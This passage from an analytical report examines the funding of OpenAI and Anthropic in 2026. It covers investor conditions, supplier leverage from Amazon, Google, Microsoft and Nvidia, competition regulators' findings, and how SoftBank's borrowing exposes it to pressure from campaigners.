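Using Berk and van Binsbergen's 20-year conversion, an 11 percent lower price raises the cost of capital by about 54 basis points, many times what their formula predicts for a large boycott of AI stocks. But the comparison exaggerates the investors' power, because the $1.4 trillion was only an asking price and investors had new reasons to expect lower profits. Even the reduced valuation was 47 percent higher than the one in March.

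The reported reasons for the slow sale are financial. Landymore (2026), relaying the Financial Times' reporting in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, writes that investors complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was spending cash too quickly. In September OpenAI had told investors that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month earlier. Investors could also buy Anthropic instead, which listed at $1.5 trillion rather than the $2 trillion first expected. AI stocks were falling generally, partly because investors feared regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

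Nobody in these accounts objected to the pursuit of superintelligence. An investor with that objection would presumably have avoided Anthropic too, yet Anthropic raised well over $100 billion in the same month. The person who told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's listing had invested in both companies. Fear of regulation is the only reported reason that a campaign could plausibly have strengthened. If campaigners make strict laws more likely, investors may pay less for AI developers even if they feel no shame about owning them.

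### What the developers need and what they have

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to spend enormous sums on chips and data centers, but in late 2026 their finances looked very different.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Spending commitments, nearly all for computing | Over $665 billion (July 2026) | About $900 billion (November 2026) |
| Annualized revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion | About $67 billion |
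| Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | Loss of $13.5 billion | Adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion |
| New money from share sales in November 2026 | $11 billion | About $117 billion |

Each company's commitments are about 13 times its annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue and profit here are based on the quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion and 11 percent margin given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Adjusted profit leaves out some costs, so the gap between the two operating results is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

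At OpenAI's recent rate of loss, the full $20 billion would cover about four and a half months. Its cash may last longer, because operating losses usually include non-cash costs such as employees' stock, and because it raised so much in March. But its $4.7 billion bank credit line, unused in March, equals only about one month of losses. OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, so it will almost certainly need to ask them for more money.

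Anthropic was much less dependent on investors even before it listed. It had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing, and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. The listing raised $91.6 billion from the public, according to Anthropic (2026). This was more than first reported because the banks running the sale used an option to buy extra shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26.0 billion for non-voting shares.

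*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, and that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from 30 September. At that rate, the new money alone would last about 20 months. If half of the public buyers had boycotted the listing and nobody had replaced them, Anthropic would have raised about $46 billion less. The remaining new money would still have covered roughly a year of commitments, and Anthropic would also have had the $131 billion.

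A developer that investors refuse to fund can also borrow from its suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which leases computing equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of promissory notes in place of rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash. This is expensive borrowing, but it lets Anthropic use the equipment without first selling shares.

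A profitable company can fund new projects from its earnings, as Google and Meta have long been able to do. Even a company that loses money can, once listed, sell shares to anyone with a brokerage account. Those buyers can decline the company's terms, but each is too small to negotiate them. A private company has to raise money from a limited number of large investors, any of whom may ask for conditions.

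OpenAI will probably leave that position soon. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027, according to Dina.

### Conditions that investors have obtained

Investors have attached conditions strong enough to affect a developer's legal structure. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, a nonprofit still controlled the business and investors' profits were capped. The investors reportedly gave OpenAI two years to become a more conventional for-profit company. If it missed the deadline, they could reclaim their money or convert it to debt. Debt, unlike shareholders' investment, must be repaid, usually with interest, so conversion could have left OpenAI owing billions while it was losing money.

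SoftBank set a shorter deadline when it agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, of which it planned for other investors to supply $10 billion, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, according to Keegan's *OpenAI completes its restructuring, now controlled by a $130 billion nonprofit*. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to TechInformed.

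It is hard to know how much effect the conditions had, because OpenAI had its own reasons to restructure. But the conditions certainly made delay expensive. This probably helped the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have held up the plan by objecting to it as the deadlines approached.

OpenAI's concessions to the California Attorney General (2025) included giving the company the same mission as the nonprofit. The agreement also confirmed that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt a model's release. The investors' own conditions had been about getting shares with an ordinary claim on profits.

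Most of the later conditions concern business milestones:

| Investor and developer | Money at stake | What the developer had to do | What the investor stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI (2026) | $35 billion | List its shares or reach undisclosed milestones | Shares at the February price, and a large cloud customer |
| Amazon and Anthropic (2026) | Up to $20 billion | Reach milestones for computing capacity | Sales of cloud services and Amazon's own chips |
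| Google and Anthropic (2026) | Up to $30 billion | Meet revenue targets, if Google chose to apply them | Evidence of growth before it paid more |
| AMD and Anthropic (2026) | Up to $5 billion | Receive and install AMD's chips | Chip sales |

Amazon's agreement to invest in OpenAI includes conditions that are common in such contracts. OpenAI's statements about itself had to be accurate, it could not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself, and regulators had to approve the purchase where the law required it. GeekWire reported that the $35 billion commitment would also lapse if a separate agreement to develop products together ended.

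Amazon blacked out several other conditions in the public copy, including the milestone that would force it to pay. One of them could concern safety, but nothing in the visible text suggests that. Bloomberg described the milestone as technological. If that is right, Amazon had promised to pay sooner the faster OpenAI's technology advanced, the reverse of what a campaigner for restraint would ask for.

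Amazon could also buy the shares early at the February price, which valued OpenAI at $730 billion. By September OpenAI was asking other investors to pay nearly twice as much. Amazon therefore had a good reason to buy early whether or not OpenAI had reached the milestone.

The Anthropic deals reward growth and purchases in a similar way. When Amazon invested in April 2026, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. AllMind, citing Amazon's accounts, noted that Amazon had still not paid $15 billion of its commitment by the end of July, and that the commitment was due to expire 30 months after a listing or similar event.

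Google and AMD had promised to invest in Anthropic if it met certain milestones. When Anthropic listed, they bought $12.5 billion of its shares and counted the purchases toward those promises, so Anthropic got the cash without having to meet all of the milestones first.

In 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy AMD stock at a set price. The warrant takes effect in stages, and AMD described it as an incentive for OpenAI to make "substantial purchases" of AMD's products.

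### What a safety condition would need

Suppose an investor promises OpenAI $3 billion, half now and half in a year, and wants outside safety testing in return. The contract needs a condition that both sides can measure, because a promise to "develop AI responsibly" would leave them arguing about what it meant. A workable condition might require OpenAI to give a named testing organization four weeks with every major model before release, and to hold back any model that exceeds an agreed level of danger. The testing period is easy to check, but the level of danger is much harder to define, and a definition written today may not suit the models of a year from now.

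Someone must then decide whether OpenAI has complied. Under Amazon's agreement, OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify that the company had kept its promises. Such certification would be a weak check on safety, because the officer would know that $1.5 billion depended on the answer. An outside tester would be more believable if the investor and OpenAI chose it together and OpenAI could not cut off the tester's access or pay.

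Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI is a useful precedent for letting an outsider judge what an AI system can do, even when a great deal of money depends on the verdict. An independent expert must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Keegan reported that verification would end the companies' revenue-sharing agreement and could end some of Microsoft's research rights early. The clause governs money and intellectual property and does not restrain AGI.

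The investor also needs a remedy if OpenAI breaks the agreement. Existing contracts suggest several:

- It could keep the second $1.5 billion.
- It could demand the first $1.5 billion back, as OpenAI's 2024 investors could have done.
- If the money was a loan, it could charge more interest. Broadcom's rate rises from 9 to 13 percent for notes issued during a breach, which adds $40 million a year for every $1 billion.

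All of these remedies could hurt the investor too. If OpenAI failed a safety test and lost $1.5 billion, the shares the investor already owned would probably fall in value. The investor would be tempted to overlook the breach, so an automatic penalty would be more convincing than one it could waive. Withholding payment also works only while the investor still owes money. Amazon had paid in full about five months after signing, so a condition on its last installment would no longer have any effect. A right to sell the shares back to OpenAI could last for years, though OpenAI would need the cash to buy them.

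None of the public terms of these investments makes funding depend on a safety test. The nearest example is from 2017, when the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he could argue for safety and vote on decisions, but the grant did not require OpenAI to pass a safety test. By March 2026, $30 million was about 0.02 percent of a single funding round.

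If only one investor asked for a safety condition, it would probably lose its place in the round. In March the average institution supplied about 0.3 percent of the money. If one of them had insisted on outside testing, the others could have replaced its money by each investing about 4 percent more. Demand was also strong in 2025, so other investors took $11 billion of SoftBank's investment instead of the $10 billion it had planned to pass on, according to RTTNews' *SoftBank Completes $22.5 Bln Second Closing Investment In OpenAI*. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly made a demand of its own, asking investors not to fund several rivals.

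An investor who asks for safety conditions risks being excluded, but every shareholder benefits if the company becomes safer, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to ask. Small investors also have less room to negotiate their own terms. OpenAI's February 2026 investors signed a common purchase agreement, and Amazon negotiated a separate letter for a further $35 billion.

A group of investors would have had a better chance of getting conditions accepted in December 2026, when OpenAI was still looking for up to $9 billion. The two dozen institutions in the March round had together supplied nearly that much, but OpenAI could easily have replaced them then. Outside testing would cost OpenAI little compared with $9 billion, unless the results delayed an important product. However, the bargaining that journalists reported was about the price.

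## Cloud and chip companies as owners

Much of the money in these funding rounds came from companies that sell computing power to the developers they fund. These companies earn money from the developers in several ways, most of which would continue if they sold their shares. If a campaign persuaded Amazon to sell its Anthropic stock, Amazon would still be one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, one of its main sales channels and one of its competitors.

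### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's final prospectus (Form 424B4), which it filed on the morning its shares began trading, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting Class N shares. Lichtenberg valued Amazon's shares at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion, based on the listing price of $83. Amazon had paid about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion.

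Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". They are also its suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend a minimum of $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and a minimum of about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. It owes those minimums even if it doesn't use the computing.

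Many businesses buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through an account they already have with one of the three clouds. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and sends Anthropic the rest, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). These sales grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025, and were about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that this lets the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Google and Amazon also sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, to many of the same customers.

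Amazon also has a claim on many more Anthropic shares than it owns. It made its early investments through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's close reading of the prospectus, reports that Amazon held notes with a principal of $6.2 billion before the listing. These convert at about $3.37 a share, or 1.84 billion shares in total. Amazon received only 293 million of these shares at the listing, because the notes cap its ownership at 12 percent and it chose not to waive the cap. The remaining 1.55 billion were worth about $128 billion at the listing price. If Amazon received them all, it would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic.

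Amazon's 14.6 percent stake already exceeds the 12 percent cap, so the cap is presumably based on more shares than those now outstanding, such as shares that would be issued if employees exercised their stock options.

The notes would slow a complete sale of Amazon's stake in Anthropic. They convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, so whenever Amazon sold shares, some of its notes could convert into new shares. Amazon could instead hold the notes until Anthropic repays them in cash, but it would then presumably receive about $5 billion for a claim worth $128 billion.

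A sale would also give the buyers votes that Amazon does not have. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The co-founders' special share would still carry 50.1 percent of the general vote.

### One dollar from investment to reported gain

Critics call these deals circular because the supplier's investment can come back to it as revenue. Suppose Amazon invested $1 in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round:

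1. Amazon pays $1 for stock at $58.90 a share, the price in that round after adjusting for a later share split.
2. Anthropic pays the $1 to Amazon's cloud business for computing, and Amazon reports $1 of revenue. That business had an operating margin of about 35 percent in 2025, so about 65 cents covers its costs and 35 cents is profit.
3. Other investors pay $83 a share when Anthropic lists. Amazon's stock is now worth $1.41, a gain of 41 cents.

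For each dollar invested, Amazon has paid a net 65 cents and holds stock worth $1.41. An ordinary investor would have paid the full dollar for the same stock. A dollar in Amazon's older notes, at $3.37 a share, had grown to about $24.60 by the listing.

Gains like these can dominate a quarter's results. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first three months of 2026, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Most of that came from a revaluation after a new funding round. By the end of September, Amazon's gains on private investments for the year had reached $62.9 billion, mostly from Anthropic, compared with after-tax net income of $77.7 billion for all of 2025. These gains leave out part of the increase in value, because Amazon records changes in the value of its notes separately from its profit.

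The valuations are also uncertain. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Amazon's and Anthropic's filings and found that on 30 September Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion.

Amazon's $18 billion covers only about a sixth of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud, so Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors. Amazon could also report such gains only because other investors were willing to pay more for the shares.

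The cheaper shares matter more for divestment than the accounting does. If Anthropic spent all of Amazon's investment on Amazon's cloud, and would otherwise have spent it elsewhere, Amazon could pay about 50 percent more for the shares than an ordinary investor and be no worse off. Some of that spending would surely have gone to Amazon anyway, so the real advantage is smaller. But a boycott of the size considered earlier would lower the share price by well under 1 percent, so a supplier with even a small part of this advantage would be willing to buy in the boycotters' place.

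### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI also combines shares with a large supply contract. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. By the September quarter, that revenue had reached $10 billion a quarter, Bishop reported. Even at that rate, OpenAI would need more than six years to use the extra $250 billion of cloud services it agreed to buy in October 2025.

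Under that agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last through 2032 and include models OpenAI develops after reaching AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies, so it can compete with OpenAI while using OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft's license remained exclusive for only a few more months. When OpenAI announced its deal with Amazon in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that nothing had changed. Microsoft still had an exclusive license to OpenAI's models, and Azure was still the only cloud that could host the basic service that lets other companies' software use them.

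In April, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms to make Microsoft's license non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). New products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. Under the October agreement, these payments would have ended early if experts had confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but they no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress.

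The published terms do not make Microsoft's license, revenue share or cloud contract depend on owning shares, so Microsoft could apparently sell its whole stake and keep all three. It would give up the gains from any further rise in OpenAI's value, and OpenAI would lose no money, computing power or customers. A campaigner who wanted Microsoft to stop supporting the pursuit of superintelligence would have to ask for much more than divestment.

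### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on AI companies' stock in nine months of 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026), nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier and almost as much as it spent buying back its own shares. The total excludes the $10 billion of Anthropic stock that Nvidia bought later, at the listing. That purchase gave it only 0.91 percent of the company.

Chips have higher margins than cloud computing, so Nvidia benefits even more from the loop. Suppose it costs Nvidia 30 cents to make chips that sell for $1. If Nvidia invests $1 in a developer and the developer spends it all on those chips, Nvidia has paid 30 cents for $1 of stock. If the developer buys through a cloud company instead, Nvidia gets back only part of the dollar.

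These investments are small relative to Nvidia's sales. At the rate of its latest quarter, when it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, $58.1 billion is about six and a half weeks of sales. Nvidia could easily afford to stop investing, but it would lose a way to help customers buy more chips. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov called the company "double exposed" because a slowdown in AI would reduce both its sales and the value of its stakes.

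Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. By the start of August 2026, Amazon had paid OpenAI all $50 billion it had promised in February, Drecksler reported, compared with about $18 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and bought $1 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing. Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion for computing through June 2033. A supplier that owns part of two competing customers has less reason to care which one wins and a strong reason to want both to keep buying.

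### What leaving would cost Amazon

At the listing price, Amazon's shares and remaining notes were worth about $289 billion. That is $271 billion more than Amazon had invested, and about 12 percent of its own market value of roughly $2.5 trillion at the end of 2025. Selling would turn this gain into cash, but Amazon would pay tax on it and miss any later increase.

The table separates the one-time costs of selling from the yearly cost of also ending the business relationship. Two of its figures are assumptions: the 10 percent drop in the stock's price from selling so much of it, and Amazon's half share of the fees the three cloud companies charge for selling Claude.

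| What Amazon would lose | Rough amount | Compared with Amazon's 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax at 21 percent, if it sold everything at $83 | $57 billion, once | 73% of net income |
| A 10 percent discount on the sale | $29 billion, once | 37% of net income |
| Profit on Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $3.9 billion a year | 5% of operating profit |
| Fees for selling Claude | At least $2.7 billion a year | 3% of operating profit |

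Amazon would still receive more than $200 billion. The discount is hard to predict, since $289 billion is more than three times what Anthropic raised from the public in its listing. Amazon could reduce the discount by selling over several years, and the cap on its notes would force it to sell fairly slowly anyway.

These estimates of the yearly costs are probably too low. Anthropic may well spend more than its minimum, and its sales through the cloud companies are growing fast. Losing Claude would also make Amazon's cloud less attractive to businesses that want a choice of models, and some might move their other computing to Google or Microsoft. However, Amazon could rent the computing to someone else, and during a shortage it might not lose the $3.9 billion at all.

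Amazon could therefore afford to leave, but its managers would have to explain to shareholders why they gave up a fast-growing investment and a large customer. Selling only the stock would be much easier to explain, especially if the managers thought the price was high. It would also affect Anthropic the least, because Anthropic would still get computing and sales through Amazon.

### Leverage without votes

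A supplier can put pressure on a developer without holding any votes. Its strongest leverage is probably computing capacity, because a developer can't train or run its models without it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may give priority to their own needs or to other customers, including Anthropic's competitors that they have invested in.

Anthropic also has little computing capacity to spare. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which pushed it from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It would therefore struggle to replace Amazon or Google as suppliers within a few months.

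Anthropic is better protected against losing a supplier over several years. Amazon accounts for about 12 percent of its $895.4 billion in computing commitments, and Google for about 14 percent. Anthropic also rents from Microsoft and SpaceX, and its models already run on several kinds of chip. If one supplier withdrew, the others would compete for the business.

The long contracts limit the suppliers' leverage too. Google's minimum runs until 2033 and Amazon's until 2036, so a threat not to renew would have little effect today. A supplier has more bargaining power when Anthropic asks for additional capacity, as it did in spring 2026, when it signed for up to five gigawatts from Amazon. It is unclear whether a supplier could raise prices before the minimums expire, because many commercial terms, including the price of Google's chips, are redacted in the public copies of the contracts, as Rijo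 noted.

Resale gives the cloud companies another way to put pressure on Anthropic. In the first half of 2026 they sold about $7.8 billion of Claude, or 48 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue. Lichtenberg, citing Bloomberg, reported that their fees rose by $2.7 billion in the same period. If those fees all came from these sales, the companies kept at least a third of what customers paid. A cloud company could demand a larger cut, promote its own models or stop selling Claude. Customers could then buy from Anthropic directly or from another cloud, but some would choose whatever was easiest to add to their existing bill.

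Some suppliers depend on Anthropic more than it depends on them. Cape Fear Advisors compared each supplier's yearly business from Anthropic with its total revenue:

- Amazon: 1.5 percent
- Microsoft: 2.1 percent
- Alphabet: 4.1 percent
- Broadcom: 39 percent
- SpaceX: 63 percent

Broadcom and SpaceX would find it very hard to threaten a customer of that size. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could do so more credibly, since losing the contract would not hurt their sales much.

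If Amazon refused to rent Anthropic more computing capacity until outside experts had tested Anthropic's latest model for dangerous abilities, that would put more pressure on Anthropic than any shareholder vote. Anthropic might agree if testing took a few weeks, but if it took a year, Anthropic would probably go to Google or Microsoft. The suppliers could prevent that by acting together, but an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer might break antitrust law. They would also be restricting their own sales, because they earn more when developers train larger models.

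There is no public evidence that Amazon or Google has made a demand like this. Zinner writes more generally that the fact that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights does not show that any of them has used those rights to apply pressure.

There is better evidence that Microsoft has used its position. It intervened when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023. OpenAI needed Microsoft's cooperation to restructure in 2025, and Microsoft gave its support in an agreement that also extended its rights to OpenAI's models and brought it $250 billion of cloud orders. These gains were mostly commercial. Microsoft later lost its exclusivity, which suggests that its leverage weakened as OpenAI found other suppliers and investors.

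### What regulators have found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

The staff found that the cloud companies received large equity stakes and rights to share in revenue. They also received certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights, which could let them influence a developer's decisions. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Some cloud companies could also see sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. The staff warned that developers might find it harder to change suppliers and that other AI companies might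 have trouble getting computing power and skilled engineers.

The FTC staff described what the contracts allowed but did not conclude that any company had broken the law, and their findings came before Microsoft lost its exclusive rights. Lina Khan opened the inquiry as the agency's chair. In November 2026, after leaving the agency, she gave Axios her personal opinion that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

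Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined more directly whether investors controlled AI developers. In November 2024 it concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, meaning the ability to significantly affect its policies. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control. OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing contributed to that decision.

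Google came closer to a forced sale in the United States. After a court ruled that it had illegally monopolized internet search, the Justice Department proposed in November 2024 that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would help its competitors. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, saying that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences, and instead asked for advance notice of new ones. Google has since invested billions more in Anthropic.

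## SoftBank and sovereign wealth funds

SoftBank and the sovereign wealth funds mainly supply money, so they can't pressure a developer by withholding chips or cloud capacity, as Amazon could. They also answer to fewer outsiders than most large investors do. Masayoshi Son, who founded and runs SoftBank, owns about a third of its shares, and the Gulf funds answer to ruling families.

### SoftBank's stake and what Son wants from it

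SoftBank made its last promised payment to OpenAI on 1 October 2026. That brought its total investment since September 2024 to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SoftBank's November results. At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March round, 13 percent is worth about $111 billion. SoftBank's stake as a whole would be worth less than SoftBank paid for it only if OpenAI's value fell below roughly $500 billion.

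Son has said for years that the purpose of this spending is artificial superintelligence (ASI). At SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2024, he predicted AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people within about ten years and called creating it his life's mission. A year later he told shareholders that SoftBank should become the leading platform company of the ASI era. By early 2026 SoftBank classed more than 60 percent of its net assets as "ASI-oriented", according to a summary of its results call in AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*.

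When SoftBank completed an earlier payment in December 2025, Son said the company was "deeply aligned" with OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity (SoftBank Group, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*). Son is hard to shame because he expects the technology to benefit everyone. SoftBank's finances are a more promising target for pressure, because the company borrowed much of the money it invested.

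### How SoftBank paid

SoftBank first sold other investments, raising $21.3 billion from shares in T-Mobile, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia in the nine months to December 2025, according to AlphaSense's summary. *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (Jiji Press, 2025) reported that SoftBank sold all its remaining Nvidia shares for $5.83 billion. SoftBank also borrowed $15.9 billion against assets it kept. In the last three months of 2025, it pledged more shares in the chip designer Arm and in its own mobile phone business for $9.1 billion of loans, according to IFR, a financial news service.

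SoftBank first funded the $30 billion it promised OpenAI in February 2026 with a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term financing. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks agreed to lend up to $40 billion for a year without collateral, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank drew $30 billion. It repaid the last $25.9 billion in September, about six months early, according to its *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026).

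SoftBank was also borrowing elsewhere. In September, about 20 banks lent it $11.87 billion for two years, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Business Standard, *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). Foreign-currency bonds sold that month covered the final $10 billion for OpenAI. By then, SoftBank had raised about $37 billion from bonds and loans during the year.

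SoftBank also arranged a margin loan, a loan secured on shares, with its OpenAI stake as collateral. Reports differ on its size. In July, 华尔街见闻's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* (2026) reported that SoftBank had cut the loan from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders found it hard to value a private company's shares. Bloomberg's September article gave the size as $10 billion. Even that is less than a tenth of the stake's value at the March price, which suggests that lenders wanted a very wide margin of safety.

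### Why debt makes an owner more vulnerable

Suppose two investors each buy a stake for $100. One uses only its own money, and the other borrows $25. The value of each stake then falls by 30 percent, to $70.

- The investor without debt has lost 30 percent of its money and can wait for the price to recover.
- The borrower still owes $25, so its own share of the value has fallen from $75 to $45, a loss of 40 percent. Its debt has risen from 25 percent of the stake's value to 36 percent.

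To bring its debt back to 25 percent of the stake's value, the borrower must sell $10 of the stake and repay $10 of the loan, leaving a $60 stake and $15 of debt. It has to sell when the price is low, and its selling may push the price lower. With a margin loan, the lender can force the borrower to act by demanding cash or more collateral.

These percentages are close to SoftBank's own limits. SoftBank says it keeps net debt below 25 percent of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35 percent in an emergency. It also keeps enough cash to repay two years of maturing bonds. OpenAI is only part of its portfolio, so a 30 percent fall in OpenAI's value alone would not take SoftBank from the first limit to the second. But Arm's value also depends on AI spending, so the two could easily fall together.

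Rating agencies noted the risk as soon as SoftBank announced its new investment in OpenAI. S&P called OpenAI one of the investments "with the weakest credit quality" in SoftBank's portfolio, IFR reported, and lowered its outlook for SoftBank from stable to negative. The Japanese agency JCR kept its rating at A, also with a negative outlook, and warned in *SoftBank Group Announces Follow-on Investment in OpenAI* (2026) that SoftBank's growing share of unlisted AI stocks made the value of its assets more volatile. S&P returned its outlook to stable in July but kept the rating at BB+, one step below investment grade, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026).

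Investors became more worried about SoftBank's debt in the autumn. In March, insuring that debt against default for five years with a credit default swap cost about 355 basis points a year, or $355,000 per $10 million insured, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group CDS Rises to Near Year-High on S&P Outlook Cut* (2026). By 5 December it cost about 585 basis points, the most since August 2009. 金融界's *软银AI豪赌告急！OpenAI失速引爆信用危机，软银CDS成本飙至2009年来最高* (2026) attributed the rise to slower revenue growth at OpenAI.

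The 230-basis-point increase in the price of insurance against a SoftBank default is far larger than the 1.7 basis points that Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives for a boycott of AI developers by a tenth of all investors. The two numbers measure different things, since the insurance price reflects the chance that SoftBank defaults. But they show that an indebted owner is much more sensitive to bad news than a developer is to losing some shareholders.

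### Lenders and shareholders as a route of pressure

A campaigner who can't persuade Son might approach the banks instead. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Japan's three largest banks all have reputations to protect, and climate campaigners have spent years pressing banks like these to stop lending to coal companies. SoftBank also sells bonds to Japanese households, who could refuse to buy them.

A few banks refusing to lend would have achieved little in September. SoftBank had asked for $10 billion and received $11.87 billion, or about $0.6 billion from the average bank, so it would still have had its $10 billion if three average banks had dropped out. A ban on lending for OpenAI would also be hard to enforce if the same bank gave SoftBank a general loan, because SoftBank could use the loan for other bills and spend its own cash on OpenAI.

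Lenders have more influence when credit is scarce, as it was by December. Higher interest rates could then keep SoftBank out of OpenAI's next funding round. Since SoftBank promised about a quarter of the money in the March round, its absence would matter far more than a university's. Pressure on the banks can no longer affect the $64.6 billion, because OpenAI already has it.

SoftBank's listed shares are easy to sell, and their price had fallen far by late 2026. By 22 October, the company's market value had halved from its peak, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026). SoftBank then reported a quarterly loss of 1.1 trillion yen (about $7 billion). In *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, Kageyama (2026) linked the loss to worries about the company's AI investments. On 20 November,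 SoftBank's shares fell as much as 16.6 percent during a general decline in technology stocks, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026).

Son's large stake makes it hard to win a shareholder vote against him, but SoftBank has changed its plans when its share price fell far enough. In March 2020, after the activist investor Elliott bought a stake and the shares fell sharply in the pandemic, SoftBank announced that it would sell up to $41 billion of assets to buy back shares and reduce debt. Elliott wanted a higher share price, as did most other shareholders. A shareholder asking SoftBank to give up a profitable investment for ethical reasons would have fewer allies.

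Financial pressure could also make SoftBank less patient with caution at OpenAI. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that the company would not list that year while it dealt with safety concerns. The following Monday, SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13 percent, Business Standard reported. Business Standard did not attribute the fall to Altman's remarks, and other AI executives were calling for a slowdown around the same time. But the delay hurt SoftBank, because it could sell or borrow against listed OpenAI shares much more easily than private ones. This gives SoftBank a reason to press for an early listing and fast growth, as it did when it made part of its 2025 investment depend on OpenAI's restructuring.

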